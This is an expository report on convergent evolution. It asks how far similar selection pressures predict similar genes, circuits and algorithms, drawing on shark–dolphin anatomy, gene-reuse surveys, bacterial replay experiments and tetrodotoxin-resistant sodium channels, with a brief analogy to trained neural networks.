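# What convergent evolution says about predicting internal mechanisms from selection pressures

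## Function, mechanism and the levels at which they are compared

Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages, such as wings in birds, bats and insects, or camera-like eyes in vertebrates and octopuses. Biologists have catalogued many such similarities in how animals look and what they can do. A separate and harder question is how often the genes, cells and circuits that produce these traits are also similar.

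A porbeagle shark and a dolphin both have a torpedo-shaped body, a narrow stalk in front of the tail and a crescent-shaped tail fin. Tunas and ichthyosaurs, a group of extinct marine reptiles, have the same body plan. Motani and Shimada (2023), in *Skeletal convergence in thunniform sharks, ichthyosaurs, whales, and tunas*, compared the vertebrae of all four groups (dolphins count as whales) and found that some of the similarity extends to the skeleton. All four have a backbone that is thick for its length, vertebrae that change shape abruptly where the tail fin begins, and joints that are closely spaced around that point. The widest vertebra averaged 9.1% of the length of the tail stem in these animals, compared with 4.9% in other swimmers. Motani and Shimada link all three features to the mechanics of swimming with the rear of the body while the front stays stiff.

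Other parts of the anatomy do not match. A run of wedge-shaped vertebrae fixes the angle of the tail fin in the porbeagle's family and in ichthyosaurs, but whales and tunas lack these vertebrae. Sharks beat their tails from side to side and breathe through gills, while dolphins beat theirs up and down and surface to breathe. Dolphins are warm throughout, like other mammals, but *Skeletons of swiftly swimming sharks* reports that the porbeagle and its relatives keep only their central red muscle and some organs warm. Unlike sharks, dolphins descend from land mammals. *Aegicetus gehennae, a new late Eocene protocetid* uses fossil vertebrae to reconstruct their lineage's change from swimming with the feet to swimming with the tail.

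Suppose someone knew the shark's anatomy in detail, but knew nothing about dolphins except that they cruise fast after fish and squid. That person would correctly predict the dolphin's outline and part of its backbone, but would be wrong about its lungs, body heat and tailbeat. This report examines the inference behind those predictions, that two systems which faced similar pressures and do similar things also work the same way inside.

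### Pressures, functions and mechanisms

A selection pressure is a feature of the environment that favours some variants over others. Cerca's *A simple conceptual framework and nomenclature* treats an environment as the sum of the pressures a lineage meets, including climate, habitat and other organisms. In a system that people train, the training objective plays the role of a selection pressure. A trait's function is what it does, described either by its effects or by which outputs follow from which inputs. Its mechanism consists of the parts that carry out the function, their organisation and the steps by which they do so.

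Homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor, like that between the arm bones in a bat's wing and a dolphin's flipper. It is the main confounder here. If two relatives share a mechanism only because their ancestor had it, the match is not evidence that similar pressures produce similar mechanisms.

The words "convergent" and "parallel" are more troublesome because biologists use them inconsistently. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* (Scossa, Bulut and colleagues, 2026) traces the terms to the late 1800s, when anatomists used "parallelism" for similarity between close relatives and "convergence" for similarity between distant ones. Nobody specified how closely related the lineages had to be. Later authors distinguished the terms by ancestral state (whether the lineages started out alike) or by mechanism (whether the same developmental machinery produces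 the trait). Cerca found four families of definition in highly cited and recent papers, and some papers used more than one.

Distinguishing parallel from convergent evolution by mechanism leads to odd results. Cerca imagines three lineages with the same new trait, produced by genes 1 and 2 in lineage A, genes 1 and 3 in B, and genes 3 and 4 in C. By this definition, A and B evolved in parallel, as did B and C, but A and C converged. The definition also cannot help to establish how often mechanisms match, because a case can be classified only after its mechanisms have been compared. Evolutionary distance does not reliably predict whether mechanisms match either. Scossa and colleagues point out that beach mice and mammoths owe their pigmentation to the same amino acid change, while populations of a single species sometimes evolve the same trait through different genetic changes.

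Scossa and colleagues use "convergent evolution" as the general term, regardless of ancestry or mechanism, which is the least confusing choice. Parallel evolution is then the special case in which the lineages start from the same ancestral state or a closely related one.

### Pattern, process and chance

A second disagreement is over whether the definition of convergence should include its cause. *The Definition, Recognition, and Interpretation of Convergent Evolution* (2015) separates pattern-based definitions, which require only that the similarity evolved independently, from process-based ones, which also require that a particular process produced it, usually natural selection under similar conditions. Under a process-based definition, anyone who calls two traits convergent is also claiming that similar pressures shaped them, often without having measured any.

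Lineages can evolve similar traits without sharing a selection pressure. Cerca notes that wings may have helped one lineage to find mates, another to escape predators and a third to hunt. Similarity can also come from constraint, when development or the available genes leave few options, and from genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies that is strongest in small populations. *What does convergent evolution mean* (2015) adds that a purely random process can generate substantial convergence, so a long list of examples proves little without a null model.

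A null model estimates how much similarity to expect by chance, without any shared selection pressure. *The genetic foundations of convergent traits* (Allard and Kumar) describes a scan of proteins from echolocating mammals that reported signs of convergence at more than 200 places in the genome. Other researchers then applied the same approach to groups with no such trait in common, such as echolocating bats and cows, and found similar levels of convergence. The count of 200 was therefore not evidence of convergence linked to echolocation, although some individual hearing genes do appear to have converged in bats and toothed whales.

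An older argument about whether evolution is predictable underlies this discussion. The palaeontologists Simon Conway Morris and Stephen Jay Gould both studied fossils from the Burgess Shale in Canada and reached opposite conclusions. According to Speed and Arbuckle (2016), in *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution*, Conway Morris holds that there are few good ways to do most things, so lineages keep arriving at the same ones. Gould stressed contingency, the dependence of outcomes on earlier events that could have gone otherwise, and thought that a rerun of life's history would produce very different organisms. Speed and Arbuckle propose measuring how frequent and how strong convergence is, and stating the level of comparison each time.

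### Levels of description

A level of description is the grain at which someone compares two mechanisms. Six of them cover most of the biological evidence.

| Level | Two systems match when |
|---|---|
| Mutation | the same change occurred at the same position in the DNA or protein |
| Gene | the same gene changed, perhaps at different positions |
| Pathway | changes affected the same chain of interacting genes or enzymes |
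| Cell type | the same kind of cell does the work |
| Circuit | cells connect and interact in the same arrangement |
| Algorithm | the same sequence of steps turns input into output |

A match at one level does not guarantee a match at the next. *Combing Transcriptomes for Secrets of Deep-Sea Survival* describes a hypothetical three-enzyme metabolic pathway in two species adapting to the same harsh conditions. In species A, the second enzyme evolves to bind its raw material more tightly. In species B, the second enzyme still binds weakly, but the first enzyme compensates by supplying more of that material. Both pathways produce the same amount of product, so the species match at the level of the pathway but differ at the level of the gene.

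Separate lineages can evolve the same trait through the same gene, which is called gene reuse, but through different mutations. Many birds that live at high altitude have haemoglobin that binds oxygen more strongly than that of their lowland relatives, and Allard and Kumar report that the mutations responsible are mostly unique to each species. The frequency of gene reuse has to be measured.

The level of comparison can also make it too easy to call two mechanisms the same. Some plants resist the herbicide glyphosate because they carry extra copies of a gene, others because of amino acid changes. Allard and Kumar count this as genetic convergence because the molecular effects are similar, but they concede that at the highest levels convergence shades into unique solutions. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* reports a similarly unclear boundary in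 its simulations. Some simulated species reached an identical trait with different patterns of gene regulation, which the paper calls "function-only convergence", but no natural cutoff separated these cases from the rest. A claim that two organisms have the same mechanism is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level of comparison.

In biology, degeneracy is the ability of structurally different systems to produce the same output. When a function is highly degenerate, we can infer little about the structure from the function alone.

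### Marr's three levels

Cognitive scientists usually use a different set of levels, following David Marr, who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks* (2025) presents his three levels as questions. At the computational level, the question is what problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would look like. At the algorithmic level, it is which representations and processes approximate that solution. At the implementation level, it is how physical parts realise those representations and processes.

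The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarises Marr's example of a cash register. The problem is addition, because shoppers expect to pay nothing if they buy nothing, and they expect the same bill whatever the order of the items. The algorithm adds the rightmost digits first and carries when the sum exceeds 9. A machine that stored numbers in binary would carry at a different point but give the same total. The implementation is wires and transistors, though gears would also work. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) illustrates this last point with a single algorithm that can run as Python code on one computer, run as C++ on another, or be carried out by a person sorting index cards.

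Function in biology roughly corresponds to Marr's computational level, despite that level's name. The algorithm row of the table is his algorithmic level. The remaining rows all fall within his implementation level, which is why biologists need the table's finer scale.

In *From computational theory to psychology and neurophysiology* (1976), an early working paper with four levels instead of three, Marr wrote that the problem determines the computation, the available hardware determines the mechanisms, and the choice of algorithm depends on both. Applied to convergence, this implies that systems under similar pressures should resemble each other most in what they compute and least in their hardware, unless they began with similar hardware. Their algorithms could be similar or different. The mice and mammoths fit this prediction because both had inherited the gene in which the shared change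 occurred. It is only a rule of thumb, but it includes two of the factors that matter, the task and the starting material.

The scheme also helps prevent the common mistake of assuming that a description of the problem also describes the mechanism. *Whither symbols* observes that modern neural networks learn to approximate symbolic systems such as computer code and mathematics. Symbols and rules may then correctly describe the problem such a network solves, even if none of its internal steps manipulate symbols.

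### Multiple realization and the differences that count

Philosophers discuss the same issue as multiple realization, the idea that one kind of mental state or process occurs in physically different systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* credits the idea to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1967 against the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to one kind of brain state. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, though their brains differ greatly. Convergent evolution was part of the argument, since unrelated animals that adapt to similar conditions will probably do so with different physical structures. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on the mushroom bodies, a quite different structure, in bees.

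Critics reply that whether two mechanisms differ depends on which differences one counts. Lawrence Shapiro compares two corkscrews, one steel and one aluminium. The metals differ, but not in any way that affects pulling corks, so the corkscrews are not different mechanisms for doing it. Shapiro then poses a dilemma. If two systems share the properties that matter for the function, they are the same realization, but if they do not, they have so little in common that grouping them yields only dull generalisations, such as that all mousetraps catch mice.

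Mark Couch disputes the other half of the claim, that the functions are the same. Octopus and primate eyes differ in their pigments, retinas and ways of focusing, and they also respond to different stimuli and at different speeds. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale object that people tend to describe the psychology coarsely ("both animals see") and the brains in fine detail, which makes it nearly certain that the functions will match and the mechanisms will not.

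Clear cases of the same function performed by different mechanisms are hard to find, as an experiment on ferrets shows. Researchers rerouted the animals' visual input to the auditory part of the brain, and the ferrets could still see, but much worse than normal ferrets, so the function was not quite the same. Their auditory cortex had also developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex, so the mechanism was not entirely different.

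Mismatches do not always increase at finer levels of detail. John Bickle points to work on fruit flies, sea slugs and mice, whose nervous systems differ greatly, showing that the same chain of signalling molecules helps turn short-term memories into lasting ones. These animals match at the molecular level but differ at the circuit level. Shared ancestry may fully explain the match.

Shapiro's dilemma seems too strong as a general rule, because two systems can both do everything a function requires and still behave differently in other respects. For prediction, a workable test is whether a difference in mechanism would change what the system does under some condition that matters. A corkscrew's colour would not, but having lungs instead of gills would, because a dolphin drowns if a net holds it underwater.

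### Neural networks in brief

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. The weights determine what the network does. They start out random, and training adjusts them by gradient descent: a program measures the network's error L on some examples, works out how a small change in each weight w would alter that error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

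new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Repeating this step many times produces a network that performs the task, without anyone specifying how it should do so. The training objective resembles a selection pressure in that respect, although training and evolution differ in ways that limit the comparison.

A representation, in a brain or a network, is a pattern of activity that carries information about something, such as the position of an edge in an image. A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out a step of processing. The induction head, a well-studied circuit in language models, continues repeated sequences. If a name followed a certain word earlier in a text, the circuit raises the probability of that name when the word comes up again. Universality is the hypothesis that networks trained on similar data form similar representations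 or circuits.

Large language models get their weights from two phases of training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. In post-training, developers train it further, for example on sample conversations, people's ratings of its answers and tasks with checkable results, until it behaves as an assistant or as an agent that carries out work. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends starting from the training objective, which people understand well, and reasoning from it to the finished system's behaviour. The comparison of the shark and the dolphin casts doubt on the further step of inferring mechanism from behaviour.

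Nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet, so people predict its behaviour in new ones from assumptions about what is inside it. One such assumption is that a model which talks about harm as humans do also has a human-like concept of harm. If similar training data and similar behaviour are weak evidence for such assumptions, the predictions are least reliable in untested situations.

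## How often separate lineages use the same genes

Biologists have more data on gene reuse than on matches at any other level of mechanism. Much of it consists of lists of examples, which cannot show how often lineages reuse genes. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, describes a catalogue of 1,008 cases in which researchers had linked a gene to an evolved difference in animals, plants or yeasts. A set of 111 genes accounted for 611 of these cases. But researchers studying a trait in a new species tend to test genes already linked to it in other species, and the catalogue omits negative results. Orgogozo concludes that the catalogue cannot show how likely a given gene is to be behind a given trait.

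### A survey of wild populations

Conte, Arnegard and colleagues (2012), in *The probability of genetic parallelism and convergence in natural populations*, tried to estimate the rate of gene reuse by fixing their search rules in advance. They searched a database for evolutionary biology papers that dealt with genes and had a title word beginning with "parallel" or "converg". Of the 1,612 papers they found, 25 met their criteria.

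Most of the criteria guarded against a specific bias. The trait had to belong to the whole organism, because defining a trait at the molecular level, such as a protein's sequence, largely determines which gene is involved. Biologists had to have known that the trait evolved repeatedly before anyone found its genetic basis. Otherwise the sample would have included traits studied only because the same gene had already been found twice. The direction of change had to be known or strongly suspected, to exclude populations that had merely returned to the ancestral form. Conte and colleagues accepted only original data from natural populations, which excluded reviews, artificial selection and laboratory evolution.

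They then looked up everything else published on the same traits in the same species, but did not follow citations to other cases, so they left out some well-known examples. For example, their search found three systems in which the gene *Mc1r* was involved in a loss of pigmentation (beach mice, White Sands lizards and Mexican cavefish), but they did not include the other known cases involving that gene.

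The 25 papers used two methods. In a mapping study, researchers cross organisms that have the new trait with organisms that have the ancestral form, then search the offspring's whole genome for stretches of DNA that tend to be inherited with the trait. They can then estimate how much each stretch contributes. In a candidate-gene study, researchers test one or a few genes they already suspect, and learn only whether those genes are involved.

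For the mapping studies, Conte and colleagues measured reuse as proportional similarity:

PS = Σᵢ min(pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂)

Here pᵢ₁ is the share of the evolved change that gene i accounts for in the first lineage, and pᵢ₂ is its share in the second. For each gene one takes the smaller share, and then adds these up. Suppose three genes affect a trait:

| Gene | Share in lineage 1 | Share in lineage 2 | Smaller share |
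|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | PS = 0.6 |

PS is 0 if the lineages have no gene in common and 1 if they use the same genes in the same proportions. In this example all three genes contribute in both lineages, so a candidate-gene study of any one of them would find full reuse. The mapping measure is stricter because it also takes into account how much each gene contributes, and gene 1 accounts for most of the effect in one lineage but little in the other.

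The results, with standard errors, were as follows. The last two rows are readings from curves fitted to the data.

| Comparison | Mapping studies | Candidate-gene studies |
|---|---|---|
| All lineages | 0.32 ± 0.10 | 0.55 ± 0.08 |
| Same ancestral form (parallel evolution) | 0.47 ± 0.15 | 0.67 ± 0.17 |
| Different ancestral forms | 0.24 ± 0.12 | 0.51 ± 0.09 |
| Most recent common ancestors | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |
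| Common ancestors about 100 million years old | about 0.1 | about 0.4 |

Gene reuse declines with the age of the common ancestor, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so age accounts for only about 6% of the variation between cases. The gap between the two methods was not statistically significant. If the gap is real, the mapping figure is probably the better guide to how much two lineages use the same genes, because it counts all the genes of moderate or large effect. It may be somewhat too low, because errors in estimating each gene's share tend to reduce the measured overlap.

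Conte and colleagues also convert the rates into an "effective" number of genes. If n genes were equally likely to produce a trait, a second lineage would use the same one as the first with probability 1/n, so a rate of 0.32 corresponds to about 3.1 genes and a rate of 0.55 to about 1.8. Real genes are not equally likely to be used, so the effective number only expresses how strongly evolution favours a few of them.

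Mutations in many different genes can usually produce the same change in a trait. Many flowers owe their colour to anthocyanins, pigments made by a pathway of nine enzymes, and a change to any of the nine should alter the colour's intensity. Researchers recorded 37 spontaneous mutations that altered intensity in the enzyme genes and another 32 in regulatory genes that control the pathway. Yet in all seven cases where researchers mapped a difference in intensity that had evolved in nature, the change was in a regulatory gene. If the evolved changes were a random draw from the spontaneous ones, this would happen about once in 200 times, since (32/69)⁷ is roughly 0.005. The supply of mutations therefore does not seem to explain the pattern by itself. One likely reason is pleiotropy, the influence of one gene on several traits, because a mutation that gives the right colour can also harm other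 parts of the plant.

### Why reuse falls as lineages diverge

*Identifying the Degree of Gene Reuse During Repeated Adaptation* (Chaturvedi, Digumarthi and Setia, 2025) distinguishes three ways that two lineages can come to use the same gene. The gene can mutate independently in each lineage. Both lineages can inherit a variant from their common ancestor (standing genetic variation). Or a variant can arise in one lineage and reach the other through interbreeding (gene flow).

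Sticklebacks, small fish that have repeatedly moved from the sea into fresh water, provide examples of both inherited variants and new mutations. Many freshwater populations have lost most of their bony armour, and Conte and colleagues report that every known case involves the gene *Eda*, although mutations in several genes of the same signalling pathway have similar effects in mammals. The marine ancestors probably already carried the useful variant. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe a hypothesis that freshwater fish also pass such variants back to marine populations by hybridising with them, and that later colonists carry the variants into fresh water again. New mutations contributed to the loss of the pelvis. Orgogozo describes a survey of 13 populations with a reduced pelvis. Nine had independent deletions, each with its own breakpoints, in the same short stretch of DNA that switches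 on the gene *Pitx1* in the developing pelvis, while the other four had no such deletion.

Only the pelvis case shows separate lineages arriving at the same gene through separate mutations. In the armour case, selection probably favoured the same inherited variant repeatedly, so the match is partly due to shared ancestry. Shared variants probably also explain some of the 0.8 that Conte and colleagues found among close relatives, and that part is weak evidence of what would happen in lineages without them.

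Related lineages lose their shared genetic variants over time. In *Divergence time shapes gene reuse during repeated adaptation*, Bohutínská and Peichel (2023) cite a population genetics result that these variants disappear after roughly 9N generations, where N is the effective population size (the number of individuals that, in effect, contribute to the next generation). For an effective size of 100,000, that is about 900,000 generations. Once the shared variants are gone and the lineages no longer interbreed, they can reuse a gene only if it mutates independently in each.

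Slower changes also make separate lineages less likely to use the same genes. Mutation rates shift along the genome, and genes move to new positions, where different regulatory DNA may affect them. The networks that control development diverge, so a gene comes to act in other tissues or with other partners. A mutation useful in one lineage may then be useless or harmful in another. Some genes disappear. Only about 30% of yeast genes have a recognisable counterpart in humans. The lineages may also meet the same challenge with different traits. Hairs and dark pigment both protect against ultraviolet light at high altitude, but there is no reason to expect the same genes to produce both.

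### What later genomic data changed

The 2012 survey started from traits and traced them to genes. Most of the newer evidence starts from an environment. Researchers compare the genomes of populations in the old and new environments, list the genes that show signs of selection, and count how many also appear on another lineage's list. Bohutínská and Peichel collected 28 sets of lineages studied this way, separated by anywhere from 80 generations to 100 million generations.

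| Separation of the lineages | Reuse fell with divergence | No clear trend | Reuse rose with divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 million generations | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Over 1 million generations | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The decline in gene reuse is clear among recently separated lineages and absent among older ones. In a set of alpine *Arabidopsis* plants, most of the decline occurred because a smaller share of adaptation used shared variants. Bohutínská and Peichel suggest that older lineages may often have already lost their shared variants, while the functions of their genes have not yet changed much. Some gene functions last so long that about half of yeast's essential genes can still be swapped with their human counterparts. Another possible explanation is that the comparisons between older lineages are worse. For example, whales have no nearly identical living relative that stayed on land,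 so researchers have to compare them with cows.

This changes the 2012 picture in two ways. First, the part of the decline that genomic data clearly support has a lot to do with lineages inheriting the same variants. Second, beyond about a million generations, the time since two lineages separated is a poor guide to whether they will use the same genes, though comparisons over a much wider range of ages could change this. Between very distantly related lineages, reuse does seem to vanish. Around 40% of the genes that appeared to be under selection in *Heliconius* butterflies at high elevation have counterparts in *Arabidopsis*, but none of these counterparts was among the genes used by the alpine plants.

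The newer percentages are not comparable with those of Conte and colleagues, because genomic studies usually divide the number of genes flagged in both lineages by the number flagged in either. Suppose two scans of a genome with 20,000 genes each flag 200 genes, and 20 of these are flagged by both. The overlap is 20/380, or about 5%. Two random lists of 200 genes would share about 200 × 200/20,000 = 2 genes, so the 20 shared genes are ten times the number expected by chance. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore recommend testing every overlap against random lists. They also warn of false matches, since a gene can show signs of selection merely because it lies close to the gene that selection acted on.

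### Replays in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can give lineages the same ancestor and the same environment, whereas wild lineages never start out exactly alike and nobody knows all the pressures they met. This comes close to Gould's idea of replaying the tape of life's history, which he believed nobody could ever do. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, point out that Gould described two different replays. One starts from identical conditions and tests how much the outcome depends on chance, while the other starts from slightly altered conditions and tests how much it depends on history. Biologists have since done both on a small scale. Orgogozo prefers to ask how predictable the outcomes are, which allows for answers between Gould's position and that of critics such as Conway Morris.

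The largest test of the first kind in this literature is by Tenaillon, Rodríguez-Verdugo and colleagues (2012), in *The Molecular Diversity of Adaptive Convergence*. They founded 115 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone adapted to 37°C, and grew them at 42.2°C, about the highest temperature they could survive in that setting. After 2,000 generations they sequenced one genome from each population. All the lines had become fitter, on average by 42% relative to the ancestor. Tenaillon and colleagues set aside one line with an unusually high mutation rate. The remaining 114 had about 11 mutations each, and they compared these lines in pairs:

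| Level of comparison | Average overlap between two lines |
|---|---|
| Mutation | 2.6% |
| Gene | 20.2% |
| Operon (neighbouring genes that are switched on together) | 24.5% |
| Functional unit (such as a protein complex) | 31.5% |

Some of this rise occurs because broader categories make matches more likely. Still, the lines share mutated genes far more often than chance would predict. *E. coli* has roughly 4,000 genes, and if each line had mutations in 11 of them picked at random, only about one pair of lines in 33 would share even one mutated gene. The gene *ybaL* had mutated in 65 lines. These mutations included substitutions, small insertions and deletions, and losses of large stretches of DNA, and many of them probably disabled the gene. Tenaillon and colleagues estimate that at least 850 sites in the genome could have produced beneficial point mutations under these conditions.

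Bacteria with identical ancestors and environments had an overlap of only 20%, while close relatives in the wild score about 0.8, but the two figures measure different things. The bacterial figure covers every gene with a mutation, including mutations that did nothing useful, while the survey of wild populations covers the main genes behind one trait that had visibly converged. The bacteria also started with no genetic variation and had to wait for new mutations. Orgogozo notes that in experiments with yeast and fruit flies, evolution from standing variation was more repeatable than evolution from new mutations.

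New mutations can also be very repeatable if the pressure is narrow enough. In another experiment that Orgogozo describes, researchers grew eight yeast populations with little sulfate. After about 200 generations, 15 of the 16 clones they sequenced had extra copies of *SUL1*, the gene for a protein that brings sulfate into the cell, and the remaining clone had other changes in the same gene.

### How earlier mutations open and close later routes

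In the heat-adapted bacteria, some mutations tended to occur together and others seldom did. Every line had a mutation in *rpoBC*, two genes for parts of the machinery that copies DNA into RNA, or in *rho*, a gene that helps to stop the copying, but lines seldom had both. Lines with *rpoBC* mutations tended to gain mutations in a group of genes including *rpoD*, and lines with *rho* mutations tended to gain them in *cls* and *iclR*. The two groups of lines had the same average fitness, so someone who knew the ancestor, the temperature and a line's final growth rate could not have told which set of genes had mutated.

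Such patterns arise from epistasis, which means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. In the simplest case, losing a gene is beneficial, so once one mutation has disabled it, a second mutation in the same gene brings no further benefit. In other cases, a mutation is helpful in one genetic background and harmful in another. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* points out that without epistasis for fitness, later mutations would not depend on earlier ones, and evolution would not be contingent in any meaningful sense.

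The best-studied example comes from the long-term evolution experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single clone. The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose. Blount, Lenski and Losos report that after more than 65,000 generations, all 12 populations grew faster and had larger cells, and that many of the same genes had mutated across the populations, though rarely at the same position. The populations' fitness was similar in the experiment's own conditions but differed considerably when researchers gave them other food.

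After about 31,000 generations, a mutant appeared in one population that could use citrate when oxygen is present. The growth medium contains a lot of citrate, but *E. coli* normally cannot use it in these conditions because it does not produce the protein that carries citrate into the cell. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, traced the ability to a duplicated stretch of DNA. The duplication placed a copy of *citT*, the gene for the carrier protein, behind a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. The new ability was very weak at first, and further mutations strengthened it. According to Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, no other population in the experiment had evolved the ability.

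The duplication may have been an extremely rare accident that could have happened in any of the 12 populations at any time, or it may have needed earlier mutations that only this population had. Lenski's laboratory had frozen samples every 500 generations, so researchers could restart the population from different points in its past. In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (2011), Blount reports finding no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, nor among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. Replays with 270 clones produced 17 citrate-using mutants, all from clones of generation 20,000 or later. By then the population had split into three branches. Of the clones that could be assigned to a branch, 8 of 37 from the branch that had produced the original mutant produced citrate users, compared with 4 of 152 from the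 other two.

The replays showed that something had changed by generation 20,000, but not what it was. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, inserted the newly switched-on *citT* into strains from throughout the population's history and competed each against a version without it. It raised fitness by about 2% in the genetic background where it had originally evolved and by about 1% in the ancestor, where the effect was close to the smallest the test can detect. It was harmful in 11 of 23 later strains, and in five of those it reduced fitness by more than 20%, apparently because the cells took much longer to start growing.

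On this evidence, the route to citrate use was probably open at the start, but a mutant with a 1% advantage would have lost out to competitors with much better adaptations to glucose. Some of those adaptations then made the citrate mutation harmful, which closed the route, but an observer judging the population's prospects by its rising fitness would have missed this. Later mutations made the citrate mutation useful again, and by then competition had slowed enough for a weak citrate user to survive until it improved.

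How rarely citrate use evolves also depends on the experimental set-up. Blount, Lenski and Losos mention a study in which researchers isolated more citrate users, but only under prolonged and intense selection for that ability. They also surveyed 51 laboratory studies on 17 species and found that populations commonly reach similar fitness but differ more in their traits and still more in their genes. In one of these studies, researchers moved bacteria from all 12 of Lenski's populations from glucose to maltose, another sugar. Their growth differed greatly at first, but after 1,000 generations their fitness was nearly the same. The longer two populations have been apart, and the more their past environments differed, the less completely they seem to converge in a new shared environment.

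### Limits of the rates

Publication bias probably raises the estimates from wild populations. A researcher who tests a candidate gene and finds nothing may never publish, whereas a mapping study can report an effect wherever in the genome it finds one. Most studies using either method can't detect genes of small effect, so the evidence is thinnest for traits that many such genes control. Chaturvedi and colleagues expect less repetition in these traits, because many combinations of genes can produce the same result. Mapping studies also often identify only a stretch of DNA. Conte and colleagues counted two overlapping stretches as the same gene, which can raise the rate because different genes inside them might be responsible. They also treated duplicate copies of a gene within a genome as different genes, which lowers the rate.

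These rates also cover only cases where both lineages evolved the trait, so a figure of 0.1 or 0.4 for distant relatives leaves out lineages that met the same pressure and evolved something else. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* (Ord and Summers, 2015) found that reports of similar adaptations become rarer with evolutionary distance, steeply for body form and less so for behaviour and physiology.

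These numbers don't apply directly to other kinds of system. Two lineages can reuse a gene only if both have it, nearly always because a common ancestor did. The rate of 0.32 reflects how many such genes were available for the traits in 25 papers and how harmful it was to change them. Two neural circuits that evolved separately, or a brain and an artificial network, have no ready-made list of corresponding parts from which to calculate pᵢ₁ and pᵢ₂. Someone would first have to decide which parts count as the same, and the result would depend heavily on that decision.

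## When a function allows few solutions and when it allows many

Similar pressures should produce similar mechanisms to the extent that the task rules out alternatives. Every lineage that performs the task must have the same arrangement of parts if only one works, but two lineages will probably have different arrangements if a thousand work. Proteins are a good place to test this because researchers can replace one amino acid with another and measure the effect.

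Suppose a lineage that succeeds at a task ends up with solution i with probability pᵢ. The probability that two independent lineages have the same solution is then

P(match) = Σᵢ pᵢ²

If a function has ten equally likely solutions, the chance that two independent lineages evolve the same one is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If one solution has probability 0.9 and the other nine split the remaining 0.1 equally, the chance is about 0.81. Frequent matches can therefore mean that few solutions exist, or that evolution reaches one of them much more easily than the others. Researchers have to test the alternative solutions to find out which explanation is right.

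### Blocking a toxin without breaking the channel

Tetrodotoxin, the poison of pufferfish and of some newts and octopuses, plugs sodium channels. These proteins produce electrical signals in nerve and muscle cells by letting sodium ions in. A sodium channel is a chain of about 2,000 amino acids folded into four similar domains around a central pore. *In Silico Analysis of Tetrodotoxin Binding in Voltage-Gated Sodium Ion Channels* (Geffeney, Cordingley and colleagues, 2022) describes two rings of amino acids at the mouth of the pore. Each domain contributes one amino acid to each ring. The inner ring (aspartate, glutamate, lysine and alanine) lets sodium through and keeps other ions out. The outer ring usually consists of two glutamates, a methionine and an aspartate, and is mostly negatively charged.

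One end of the toxin is positively charged and fits into this opening. According to *The Chemistry and Biology of the Tetrodotoxin Natural Product Family*, images of a human channel with the toxin in place show this end bound to the aspartate and glutamate of the inner ring, two glutamates of the outer ring, and a neighbouring aromatic amino acid (one with a flat ring of carbon atoms) in domain I.

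Changing any of these contacts might weaken the toxin's binding. *Predicting Structural Details of the Sodium Channel Pore* reports at least ten amino acids whose replacement weakens binding more than twofold. But the channel must still conduct sodium and little else. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* explains that replacing the inner ring's lysine with glutamate makes the channel admit potassium and calcium as well. An animal with such a channel would resist the toxin but lose control of its nerves. Workable changes are therefore limited to the outer ring and a few nearby positions.

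Resistant animals fit this expectation. Kuznetsov, Vlasenko and Magarlamov (2025), in *Voltage-Gated Sodium Channel Substitutions Underlying Tetrodotoxin Resistance in Nemerteans*, examined the channels of 22 species of ribbon worm, a group of mostly marine worms that includes both toxic and non-toxic species. All 22 had the standard inner ring, while the outer ring varied. Sixteen had changes already linked to resistance in other animals:

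| Position | Change | Loss of toxin sensitivity, measured in other animals' channels | Some animals with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain I, beside the inner ring | aromatic to non-aromatic amino acid | up to 2,500-fold | newts, 7 ribbon worm species |
| Domain II, outer ring | glutamate to aspartate | about 3,000-fold | a clam, 3 ribbon worm species |
| Domain III, outer ring | methionine to threonine | about 15-fold | newts, blue-ringed octopus, 3 ribbon worm species |
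| Domain IV, outer ring | aspartate to asparagine | about 40-fold or 300-fold, depending on the study | garter snakes, 7 ribbon worm species |
| Domain IV, outer ring and next position | aspartate and glycine to serine and aspartate | about 30,000-fold | newts, 4 ribbon worm species |

Some of the worms probably inherited their changes from a common ancestor, since species of the same genus often share them. Kuznetsov and colleagues also did not test the toxin on the worms' own channels. Still, worms, molluscs, newts and snakes have evolved separately for hundreds of millions of years, and their changes fall on the same few of about 2,000 positions.

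The replacements also make chemical sense. Asparagine is almost the same size and shape as aspartate but has no charge, so substituting it removes one of the toxin's attachments while disturbing the pore very little. A single DNA mutation can make this change. In terms of the formula, few solutions exist and this one is easy to reach.

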